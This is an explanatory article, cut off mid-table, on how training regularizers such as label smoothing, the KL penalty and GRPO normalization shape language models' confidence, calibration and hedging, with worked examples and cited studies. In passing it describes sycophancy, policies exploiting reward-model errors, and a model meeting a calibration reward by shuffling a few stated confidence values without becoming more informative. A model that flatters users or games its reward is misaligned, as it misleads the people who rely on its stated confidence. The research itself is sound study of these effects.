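# How Regularization Settings in Training Affect the Uncertainty, Hedging and Deference of Language Models

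## What are these training settings, and how could they affect honesty?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it further on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers that receive high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks the answer, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

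At each stage, developers also choose regularizers. A regularizer is anything in training, other than the data and the main objective, that pushes a model toward some solutions over others. Five common ones are label smoothing, dropout, weight decay, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. Engineers usually set them to keep training stable or raise scores, but several directly affect how a model spreads probability over possible answers. They might therefore also shape the model's epistemic disposition, meaning how it consistently handles what it does not know. This covers how sure it is, how it hedges, when it declines to answer, and when it gives way to a user who disagrees.

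### From scores to probabilities

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose that a model can answer only Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne. The network computes a raw score for each option, its logit. Say the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

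Canberra gets 0.665, Sydney 0.245 and Melbourne 0.090.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, here $-\ln 0.665 = 0.41$. It reaches zero only if the model gives Canberra all the probability. A model that already answers every training question correctly can therefore still lower its loss by becoming more confident, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

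Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out a distribution is. The example has an entropy of 0.83. Certainty would give 0, and an even three-way split would give the maximum, $\ln 3 = 1.10$.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and it depends on which of the two comes first. Suppose RL moves the model from the probabilities above, now the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to a new policy $\pi$ with 0.98 on Canberra and 0.01 on each of the others. Then

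- reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_k \pi_k \ln(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref},k}) = 0.33$;
- forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_k \pi_{\text{ref},k} \ln(\pi_{\text{ref},k}/\pi_k) = 0.72$.

The gap widens as the policy approaches certainty. Reverse KL levels off at 0.41, while forward KL grows without limit, because the reference still gives Sydney and Melbourne a third of the probability and the policy gives them almost none. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in RL training, where reverse KL penalizes a policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference but hardly penalizes it for dropping outputs that had some probability under the reference. Papers sometimes swap the two names, so only the formula reliably shows which one a paper uses.

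### Five settings and their defaults

**Label smoothing** changes the target in supervised training by mixing the original label with a uniform distribution (*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, 2026). With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for Canberra drops from 1 to 0.933 and each wrong answer gets 0.033. The loss is then lowest at a finite logit gap between Canberra and each wrong answer, about 3.3. Engineers use label smoothing against overconfidence and mislabelled data, mostly in classifiers and translation systems. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) notes that it is not widely used in SFT of large language models.

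**Dropout** switches off a random part of the network at each training step to prevent overfitting, so that features don't depend too heavily on one another. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace its decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in models such as GPT-2, and then to no reported use in LLaMA. Large models now typically train on each pretraining text only once, so they overfit little. Dropout is still used in fine-tuning that passes over the same data several times.

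**Weight decay** shrinks all of a model's weights a little at each training step. AdamW, a standard optimizer, does this by subtracting $\gamma\lambda\theta$ from each weight $\theta$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give 0.1 as the usual $\lambda$ in pretraining. They add that the purpose of weight decay in pretraining has shifted from preventing overfitting to keeping optimization stable.

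In RL, the **entropy bonus** rewards a policy for keeping its output distribution spread out. Without this or a similar pressure, a model may settle early on one way of answering and stop exploring. "Entropy regularization" can also mean penalizing high entropy, as *Entropy Regularization* (2026) does during fine-tuning on verified demonstrations, so readers need to check which meaning is intended.

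The **KL penalty** charges a policy in RL for moving away from a reference model, often the SFT model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is needed because a policy trained on reward alone will exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists symptoms of this, including repeated text and sudden switches of language. Most RLHF systems use the penalty, but it is far from universal in RL, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that did better without it.

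We can compare the five settings by their defaults, meaning the state each would move a model toward if the data and the reward had no influence.

| Setting | Where developers use it | Usual reason | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Supervised training | Less overconfidence, tolerance of bad labels | Uniform distribution |
| Dropout | Fine-tuning over several passes; older pretraining | Less overfitting | None of its own; favours answers that survive the loss of any one feature |
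| Weight decay | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Stability | Small weights |
| Entropy bonus | RL | Exploration | Uniform distribution |
| KL penalty | RL, above all RLHF | Protection against reward-model errors | The reference model's own probabilities |

Label smoothing and the entropy bonus are closely related, although they are used at different stages of training. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) showed that label smoothing amounts to adding $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ to the loss, where $u$ is the uniform distribution, and that reversing the direction of the KL term gives a penalty on low entropy. Since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \ln K - H(p)$ for $K$ options, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model gives every option equal probability.

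That difference in reference is where honesty could come in. A uniform default is the same for every question, so it takes confidence away from what a model knows well and from what it is guessing at. A reference model's uncertainty varies from question to question. Lambert derives the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalized objective:

$$\pi_\star(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

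If Canberra gets a reward of 1 and the other cities get 0, the probability of Canberra rises from 0.665 to only 0.69 with $\beta = 10$, to 0.84 with $\beta = 1$, and to more than 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$. Sydney stays 2.7 times as likely as Melbourne in all three cases. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the penalty preserves both the reference model's uncertainty and any unwarranted certainty.

Weight decay and dropout affect a model's answers less directly, because neither is defined in terms of its output distribution. Weight decay can still flatten the probabilities, since smaller weights can produce smaller logits.

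### Explicit settings, implicit effects

Researchers often call some of these settings "implicit regularization", a confusing term because they use it in different ways. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, complained that the field used "explicit" and "implicit" inconsistently. They proposed calling a technique explicit if its sole purpose is to limit a model's effective capacity and one can easily add or remove it. By that definition, weight decay and dropout are explicit. Yet Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, list weight decay and label smoothing as implicit. Lambert uses "implicit regularization" to mean RL's tendency to disturb old knowledge less than SFT does, even without a penalty.

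Engineers choose all five settings explicitly. They write label smoothing, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty into the objective, and turn on dropout and weight decay in the training procedure. The effect on behaviour is implicit, because someone who picks a value for $\beta$ is seldom thinking about how often the model will admit ignorance.

Two further settings are regularizers only in a looser sense, because their designers had no default in mind. Both appear in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RL method that samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Clipping thresholds* remove the incentive to change a token's probability further once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a set range, so that one batch of samples doesn't change the policy too much. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Clip-Low Increases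 Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that, as a side effect, the lower threshold makes the policy more random and the upper one makes it less random, even when the rewards are pure noise. *Advantage normalization* divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts all groups on one scale, but it also has a side effect on the model's stated confidence.

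### Probabilities, words and actions

Uncertainty can show at three levels, and a training setting may move one without the others.

*Token confidence* is the probability a model assigns to the answer it gives. Researchers read it from the model's outputs or estimate it by sampling many answers. *Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model states, as a number ("80% sure") or in words such as "probably" and "certainly". *Action* is what the model does when it is unsure. It may answer anyway, abstain by writing "I don't know", or drop a correct answer because the user objects. Agreeing with a user's stated view against the evidence is called sycophancy.

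Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make nearly the same distinctions, except that they count hedging as behaviour. They warn that the signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. They also note that users see only the generated text.

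Only words and actions are directly matters of honesty, because honesty concerns what a speaker leads a listener to believe, and a listener learns nothing from a softmax output. The model in the example will sample "Sydney" about one time in four. If it then says "The capital is certainly Sydney", it misrepresents its confidence, since Sydney had a probability of only 0.245. With the same probabilities, it could say "Possibly Sydney, but check" without misleading anyone. A regularizer that lowers Canberra's probability from 0.665 to 0.55 does not by itself change any claim the model makes. Token confidence still matters indirectly, because it affects which answers the model gives and is a natural candidate for what honest words should match.

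### Calibration, discrimination and temperature

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

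A model might give 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The first bin's accuracy is 80%, so its confidence is off by 0.10. The second bin's confidence matches its accuracy, so the ECE is 0.05. Lower is better, though the figure depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

A second model gives the same hundred answers and attaches 70% confidence to every one. Seventy are right, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The model lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Counting ties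 as half, the first model scores 0.62 and the second scores 0.5.

Real training runs show the same split. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalized badly calibrated statements of confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted its probability among a few confidence values it used often, which was enough to get the average right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbal, behavioural and internal signals and found ECEs of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to rank. But resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between low and high confidence, was more than twice as high for the behavioural signal as for the verbal one. The ECE comparison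 is rough because it pooled somewhat different questions for each signal. Even so, a low ECE by itself is weak evidence that a model's confidence carries information about whether its answers are correct.

Temperature scaling, a useful baseline, divides every logit by one number $T$, which researchers fit on held-out data after training. A large $T$ pushes the probabilities toward uniform, and a $T$ near zero puts almost all the probability on the top answer. At $T = 2$, the probability of Canberra falls from 0.665 to 0.506, but it remains the top answer. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers, so it doesn't change accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. A regularizer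 that only flattens every distribution therefore achieves little that temperature scaling couldn't achieve after training with very little computation. To be more useful, a regularizer has to lower the model's confidence specifically where the model is likely to be wrong.

### What would count as evidence

The strongest experiment on these questions changes one setting, holds the data and reward fixed, and measures what the model writes or does. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) come close to this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B to state, as a percentage from 1 to 99, the probability that disturbing a given gene would strongly affect cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual laboratory result. Ordinary GRPO produced an ECE of 0.29. Removing the division by the standard deviation lowered ECE to 0.04 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72,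 while accuracy barely changed (0.67 and 0.68).

Their analysis also explains the result. When a forecast moves from 90% to 95%, the reward rises by 0.05 if the effect appears and falls by 0.69 if it does not. The larger loss discourages overconfidence. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which is largest when a confident forecast fails, so the loss shrinks to roughly the size of the gain. Training then favors bolder forecasts whenever the effect is more likely than not. In a synthetic version of the task, GRPO pushed the forecasts to 1% or 99%. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that with other reward scales, the distortion can instead flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

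Bereket and Leskovec also varied the clipping threshold, from 0.2 down to 0.001, and calibration barely changed. So Park and colleagues' finding about entropy does not automatically apply to calibration.

Most other evidence is limited in some way. Han and colleagues varied weight decay while keeping everything else fixed, but they measured loss and task performance, not confidence. They did find that testing a model too early can mislead. For a Llama-2 model with a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues linked weak regularization to poor calibration in image classifiers, but wrote that they could not claim causality. Comparisons between finished commercial models are weaker evidence still, because the models differ in data, reward and settings all at once, and their makers publish little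 that would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The work is therefore left largely to outside researchers, who are limited to models small enough for them to retrain.

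## Why is a pretrained model's confidence roughly right, and what upsets it?

Base models, which have only been pretrained, are often well calibrated on questions that resemble their training text, even though nothing in pretraining compares their confidence with their accuracy. The calibration comes from the loss, which also explains how a regularizer can disturb it.

### Why cross-entropy favors calibration

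Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on some group of questions, but that answer is right 60% of the time. Counting only whether the top answer is right, the average cross-entropy is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$. A probability of 0.6 would reduce it to 0.673, the lowest possible value. Statisticians call a loss *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper.

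Minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration, because the model may be unable to produce the right probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Points of one class lie evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and points of the other between −1 and 3. Both classes are equally likely in the overlap, and the class is certain outside it. The true probability therefore changes in steps, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its probabilities are miscalibrated even at its lowest possible loss.

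Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it can't lower its loss just by remapping its own probabilities, for instance by turning every 0.7 into 0.6. Such a model can still be far from the best possible one. A deep network can learn simple remappings fairly easily, so thorough training should use up any gains they offer. Błasiok and colleagues present this last step as a plausible heuristic, not a theorem.

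Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the idea to language models with a single, very simple remapping. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. Let $A$ be the set of outputs that the model gives more than some threshold probability. Their calibration gap is the difference between how often the model produces an output from $A$ and how often the training text contains one:

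$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

Now multiply the probability of every output in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 - \hat p(A) + s\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

The term with $\ln s$ is the gain from making the outputs in $A$ likelier, and the last term is the cost of taking that probability from everything else. Differentiating at $s = 1$, where the model is unchanged, gives

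$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

The size of this slope is $\delta$. If the slope is not zero, some other value of $s$ gives a lower loss. With $\hat p(A) = 0.7$ and $p(A) = 0.6$, the slope is 0.1, and setting $s = 0.64$ lowers the loss by 0.023, the same gain as in the example above. A model that can represent this rescaling and has trained long enough should therefore have a small $\delta$.

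This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one threshold, whereas ECE measures calibration across the whole range of confidence. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all outputs has a $\delta$ of zero even though it has learned nothing.

### Calibrated models still state falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues use $\delta$ to show that a well-calibrated base model has to make certain errors. They turn the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. They then test the classifier on an even mix of true statements from the training distribution and random plausible falsehoods. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate on this "Is-It-Valid" task, then

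$$\text{rate of false outputs} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false outputs. For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 false dates and two valid outputs, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is tiny. If the training text never mentions the date, no classifier can pick it out. The error rate on the Is-It-Valid task is then high, and so is the rate of false outputs.

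The argument also gives a rough minimum for a base model's error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once estimates how much the text leaves out.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its outputs look nothing like the training text, so its $\delta$ is large. Calibration in this sense can therefore conflict with avoiding false statements. Kalai and colleagues don't regard false statements as inevitable after pretraining. They think models keep making them mainly because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

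### What a regularizer changes

Kalai and colleagues analyze the loss by itself. Adding a regularizer takes one more step, which is an inference from their formula and not a result they state. Suppose that training minimizes $\mathcal{L} + \lambda R$, where $R$ is the regularizer and $\lambda$ its weight. At the optimum, the slope of the sum is zero, so the slopes of its two parts cancel:

$$\hat p(A) - p(A) = -\lambda \left.\frac{dR}{ds}\right|_{s=1}$$

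On the training distribution, the calibration gap $\delta$ now equals $\lambda$ times the size of the regularizer's slope, and the slope's sign determines the gap's direction. If $R$ rises as the model becomes more confident, the model ends up less confident than the data warrant. A regularizer thus permits miscalibration in the direction that lowers $R$, up to the point where going further would raise the loss as fast as it lowers $\lambda R$.

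Take the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\hat p)$, which draws a model toward the uniform distribution $u$ and amounts to label smoothing. Its slope is $\hat p(A) - u(A)$, so the optimum is

$$\hat p(A) = \frac{p(A) + \lambda\,u(A)}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalty distorts confidence most where the evidence is strongest. Suppose there are three possible cities, $A$ contains only Canberra, and $\lambda = 1/9$, which corresponds to a smoothing rate of 0.1. If the training text gives Canberra as the answer 90% of the time, the model's confidence in Canberra settles at 0.843, nearly six points too low. At 40%, it settles at 0.393, less than one point too low.

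Replacing the uniform distribution with a reference model makes the gap proportional to the difference between the reference and the data, so a reference that matches the data causes no gap. This is reassuring only when the main objective is cross-entropy. In RL, the main objective is a reward, whose gradient usually has nothing to do with calibration.

The formula is harder to apply to weight decay, which acts on weights rather than probabilities. This would require knowing how much the weights must grow or shrink for the model to rescale its outputs. AdamW also applies the decay separately from the gradient of the loss, so the equality would hold only approximately. Dropout does not add a fixed penalty to the loss.

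The closest published result comes from Błasiok and colleagues. They consider a model that minimizes squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the model's complexity. They assume that the model can represent any mild remapping of its probabilities, and that doing so raises the complexity by at most one unit. Remapping then adds at most $\lambda$ to the objective through the complexity term, so it cannot reduce the optimal model's squared error by more than $\lambda$. They prove that the model's smooth calibration error, a measure similar to ECE that doesn't use bins, is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For example, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.1. The theorem doesn't determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and nobody knows whether commonly used regularizers satisfy its assumptions.

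A regularizer that increases $\delta$ reduces the lower bound on false outputs, but the model does not necessarily produce fewer of them. For example, a regularizer that pulls predictions toward uniform moves probability from the right birthday mostly to the 364 wrong ones, and very little to "I don't know".

### Training data and new data

The argument so far covers only the distribution the model trained on, where a regularizer can only worsen calibration or leave it unchanged. Users also ask new questions, and a regularizer can improve calibration on those.

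A network that has learned a small dataset completely can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, which is justified on the training questions but not on new ones. Suppose such a model is 99% sure on average but right on only 85% of new questions. A regularizer that holds its confidence at 90% leaves it ten points underconfident on the training questions, where it is always right, but cuts its overconfidence on new ones from fourteen points to five. The regularizer moves the model away from the training data's probabilities in both cases, but on new questions this happens to offset some of its overconfidence.

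This explains why calibration research on image classifiers and on language models seems to disagree. Błasiok and colleagues note that older image classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so a low training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Large language models see most of their pretraining text only once, so each batch is nearly equivalent to new data. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) add in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse.

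Regularizers that lower confidence should therefore help little in single-pass pretraining and more in fine-tuning, where several passes over a small dataset can make a model overconfident again. They might also help when the questions differ from those in training. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested the early language models BERT and RoBERTa on inference, paraphrase and commonsense tasks. The models were calibrated on data similar to their fine-tuning data, and temperature scaling improved their calibration further. Label smoothing helped on data from other domains. Both models are small classifiers by today's standards, so the result is at best suggestive for current systems.

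### From tokens to answers

The pretraining loss applies to tokens, but people care about answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and a model could have sensible probabilities for each next token without having sensible confidence in Paris.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this second kind of confidence, which they call semantic. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if the largest group's answer is right. This method uses sampling to estimate token confidence rather than verbalized confidence.

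Their theory predicts when such confidence should be calibrated. To lower its loss, a model that is 70% confident but 60% accurate would have to make every phrasing of its top answer a little less likely, starting with the first token. It can learn to do this only if it can already predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but usually not for a long math problem, because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

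The study ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It tested both base models and instruct models, which have had further training to follow instructions, often with RL. Two of the four question sets contained math problems, GSM8K at grade-school level and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly at competition level. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contained factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for one of three answer styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

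Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on both math and trivia when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, although earlier studies with multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. To see which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated. This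 fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO step changed the data as well as the objective.

Reasoning before answering upset calibration in a different way, by making base models underconfident on math problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right result and the others scatter, confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer may be right on nearly every such problem. Instruct models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The same base models were calibrated on math when they had to answer immediately, so math itself was not the cause.

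To check the proposed mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted small add-on modules to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each module learned to predict the model's distribution of final answers to GSM8K questions without any intermediate reasoning. Where this prediction was accurate, calibration tended to be good. This evidence is correlational, and the theory is only partly proved. They proved that calibration is equivalent to having no useful remapping left, but their claim that pretraining finds the remappings that are easy to learn relies on weaker results and conjecture. They predict calibration only for questions that resemble the training text, so they would not expect a base model to be calibrated on, for example, a test built from popular misconceptions.

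None of these comparisons varied a regularizer, but they suggest that its effect would be easiest to detect in short answers from base models, because these start out close to calibrated.

### After reinforcement learning

The best-known plot of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It compares GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Confidence was the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. The pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, but after post-training, which included RLHF, they lay well away from it.

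The reward is a better explanation for the change than a loss of knowledge. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a model whose best answer is right 60% of the time scores highest on average by always giving that answer. Cross-entropy would have left the probability of that answer at 0.6. The model probably did not lose knowledge, because OpenAI also reported that the base and RLHF models scored equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams.

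RL doesn't have to harm calibration, because its reward can be a proper score, as it was for Bereket and Leskovec's gene forecasts. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration under DPO, PPO (an older RL method) and GRPO to reward maximization. It also reports that a round of SFT after RL restored a Qwen3 model's calibration on seven benchmark tasks.

The GPT-4 plots cannot show how much any regularizer contributed, because OpenAI withheld the training method. Outsiders do not know whether it included a KL penalty or how large the penalty was. There is even less evidence for later releases. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the reports on about 25 major releases after GPT-4 from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Like Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense in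 their smaller check, they found no calibration metrics in any, although some of the reports give accuracy on factual questions. The survey, published in November 2026, ends with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it does not cover the newest models.

Hu and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between calibration and current methods of making models helpful and safe. The GPT-4 plots and the Mistral comparison are consistent with this. But the size of the effect in today's models is unknown, because only one before-and-after comparison is public for large commercial models.

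### Long text

Even a base model that gives well-calibrated short answers can be poorly calibrated over several paragraphs. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures this with a different notion of calibration. A model is *entropy calibrated* if its average uncertainty when generating text (its entropy) equals its average log loss when predicting text written by people.

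The study tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to coding problems. Each model continued 5,000 openings for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the passage went on, but in the models' own text, entropy per token kept rising. The models therefore became increasingly uncertain relative to how well they predict human writing.

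The cause is that the model learns in pretraining to predict each token from text that people wrote, but generates by continuing from its own output. Its small mistakes therefore accumulate. Cao and colleagues use a simplified model of this in which a token that occurred only once in the training data disrupts everything after it. Human language has so many rare words and ideas that more data hardly reduces the chance of encountering one. Code is less varied, so code generation should improve faster with scale.

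The measurements roughly agree. For text, calibration error was proportional to model size raised to the power of about −0.05, so making a model ten times larger reduces the error by about 11%. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase roughly halves the error. The researchers caution that three datasets are too few to establish the link with rare tokens.

This limits the argument about $\delta$, which requires a model that can represent the rescaling. For long text, the model would have to adjust each token's probability according to how uncertain everything after it will be. Cao and colleagues proved that a correction of this kind can restore entropy calibration without raising the log loss, but their procedure is far too slow to use. The same difficulty may have affected the base models that became underconfident when they reasoned, since they also had to generate early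 tokens without information about how the text would end. Neither study tested that connection.

Developers make long text coherent by sampling at a lower temperature or by instruction tuning. In the experiments, both reduced entropy and raised the loss on human text. Entropy ended up too low in the largest instruction-tuned models. A regularizer that pulls predictions toward uniform would therefore add to a base model's excess uncertainty in long text, but might offset some of a large instruction-tuned model's overconfidence.

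## Does label smoothing make a language model unsure in the right places?

Several groups have tested label smoothing on language models and agree that it can reduce the overconfidence that fine-tuning causes. It is less clear whether a smoothed model becomes less sure mainly where it is likely to be wrong, or less sure of everything.

### The smoothed loss and its optimum

Let $q_k$ be the probability that the model gives to option $k$ out of $K$, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With a smoothing rate $b$, the loss for one example is

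$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LS}} = -\sum_{k}\left[(1-b)\,y_k + \frac{b}{K}\right]\ln q_k$$

Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, the optimum equals the average target. If option $k$ is correct with true probability $p_k$, this is

$$q_k = (1-b)\,p_k + \frac{b}{K}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and four options, a true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.916, 0.60 becomes 0.565, and 0.25 stays at 0.25. The reduction is $b(p_k - 1/K)$, so the highest probabilities again fall the most.

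In a language model the options are tokens, and $K$ may be 128,000. The term $b/K$ is then less than one millionth, so smoothing cuts every sizeable probability by about a tenth: 0.99 becomes 0.891, 0.60 becomes 0.540 and 0.25 becomes 0.225. The removed probability goes almost entirely to tokens that make no sense in context. Sampling at temperature 1 from a model exactly at this optimum would produce a random token about one time in ten.

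In multiple-choice tests, researchers often take only the probabilities of the answer options and rescale them to add up to one, which cancels the cut from smoothing. If the four letters A to D share all the probability before smoothing and A has 0.99 of it, A has 0.891 out of 0.9 afterwards, which rescales to 0.99. At the optimum, smoothing over a large vocabulary would therefore leave confidence on such a test unchanged. Any improvement has to come from its effect on a model that has not reached the optimum, or from how it changes the model's behaviour on new questions.

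The confidence penalty that Pereyra and colleagues proposed in 2017 subtracts $\beta H(q)$ from the loss, which reverses the direction of the KL term in label smoothing. The smoothing term grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero, but the confidence penalty's KL term can never exceed $\ln K$, so the penalty lowers near-certain probabilities less. With four options, $\beta = 0.1$, and the three other options equally likely, the penalty's optimum lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.566, almost the same as smoothing does, but it lowers 0.99 only to 0.980, while smoothing lowers it to 0.916.

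That advantage depends on there being few options. With 128,000 tokens and the same $\beta$, the optimum for 0.99 falls to about 0.76, because spreading a little probability over so many tokens adds a lot of entropy.

### Experiments on fine-tuned models

Language models seem to need such a correction during instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) separated the effect of this training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, and found that the training was the root cause of the overconfidence.

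Huang and colleagues tested whether label smoothing helps. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three sets of example instructions and answers (Alpaca, Tulu3Mixture and OpenHermes), once without smoothing and once with a rate of 0.1. All runs used a dropout rate of 0.1. The models then answered multiple-choice questions after seeing five worked examples. The results on MMLU were:

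| Fine-tuning data | Model | Accuracy, $b=0$ | Accuracy, $b=0.1$ | ECE, $b=0$ | ECE, $b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
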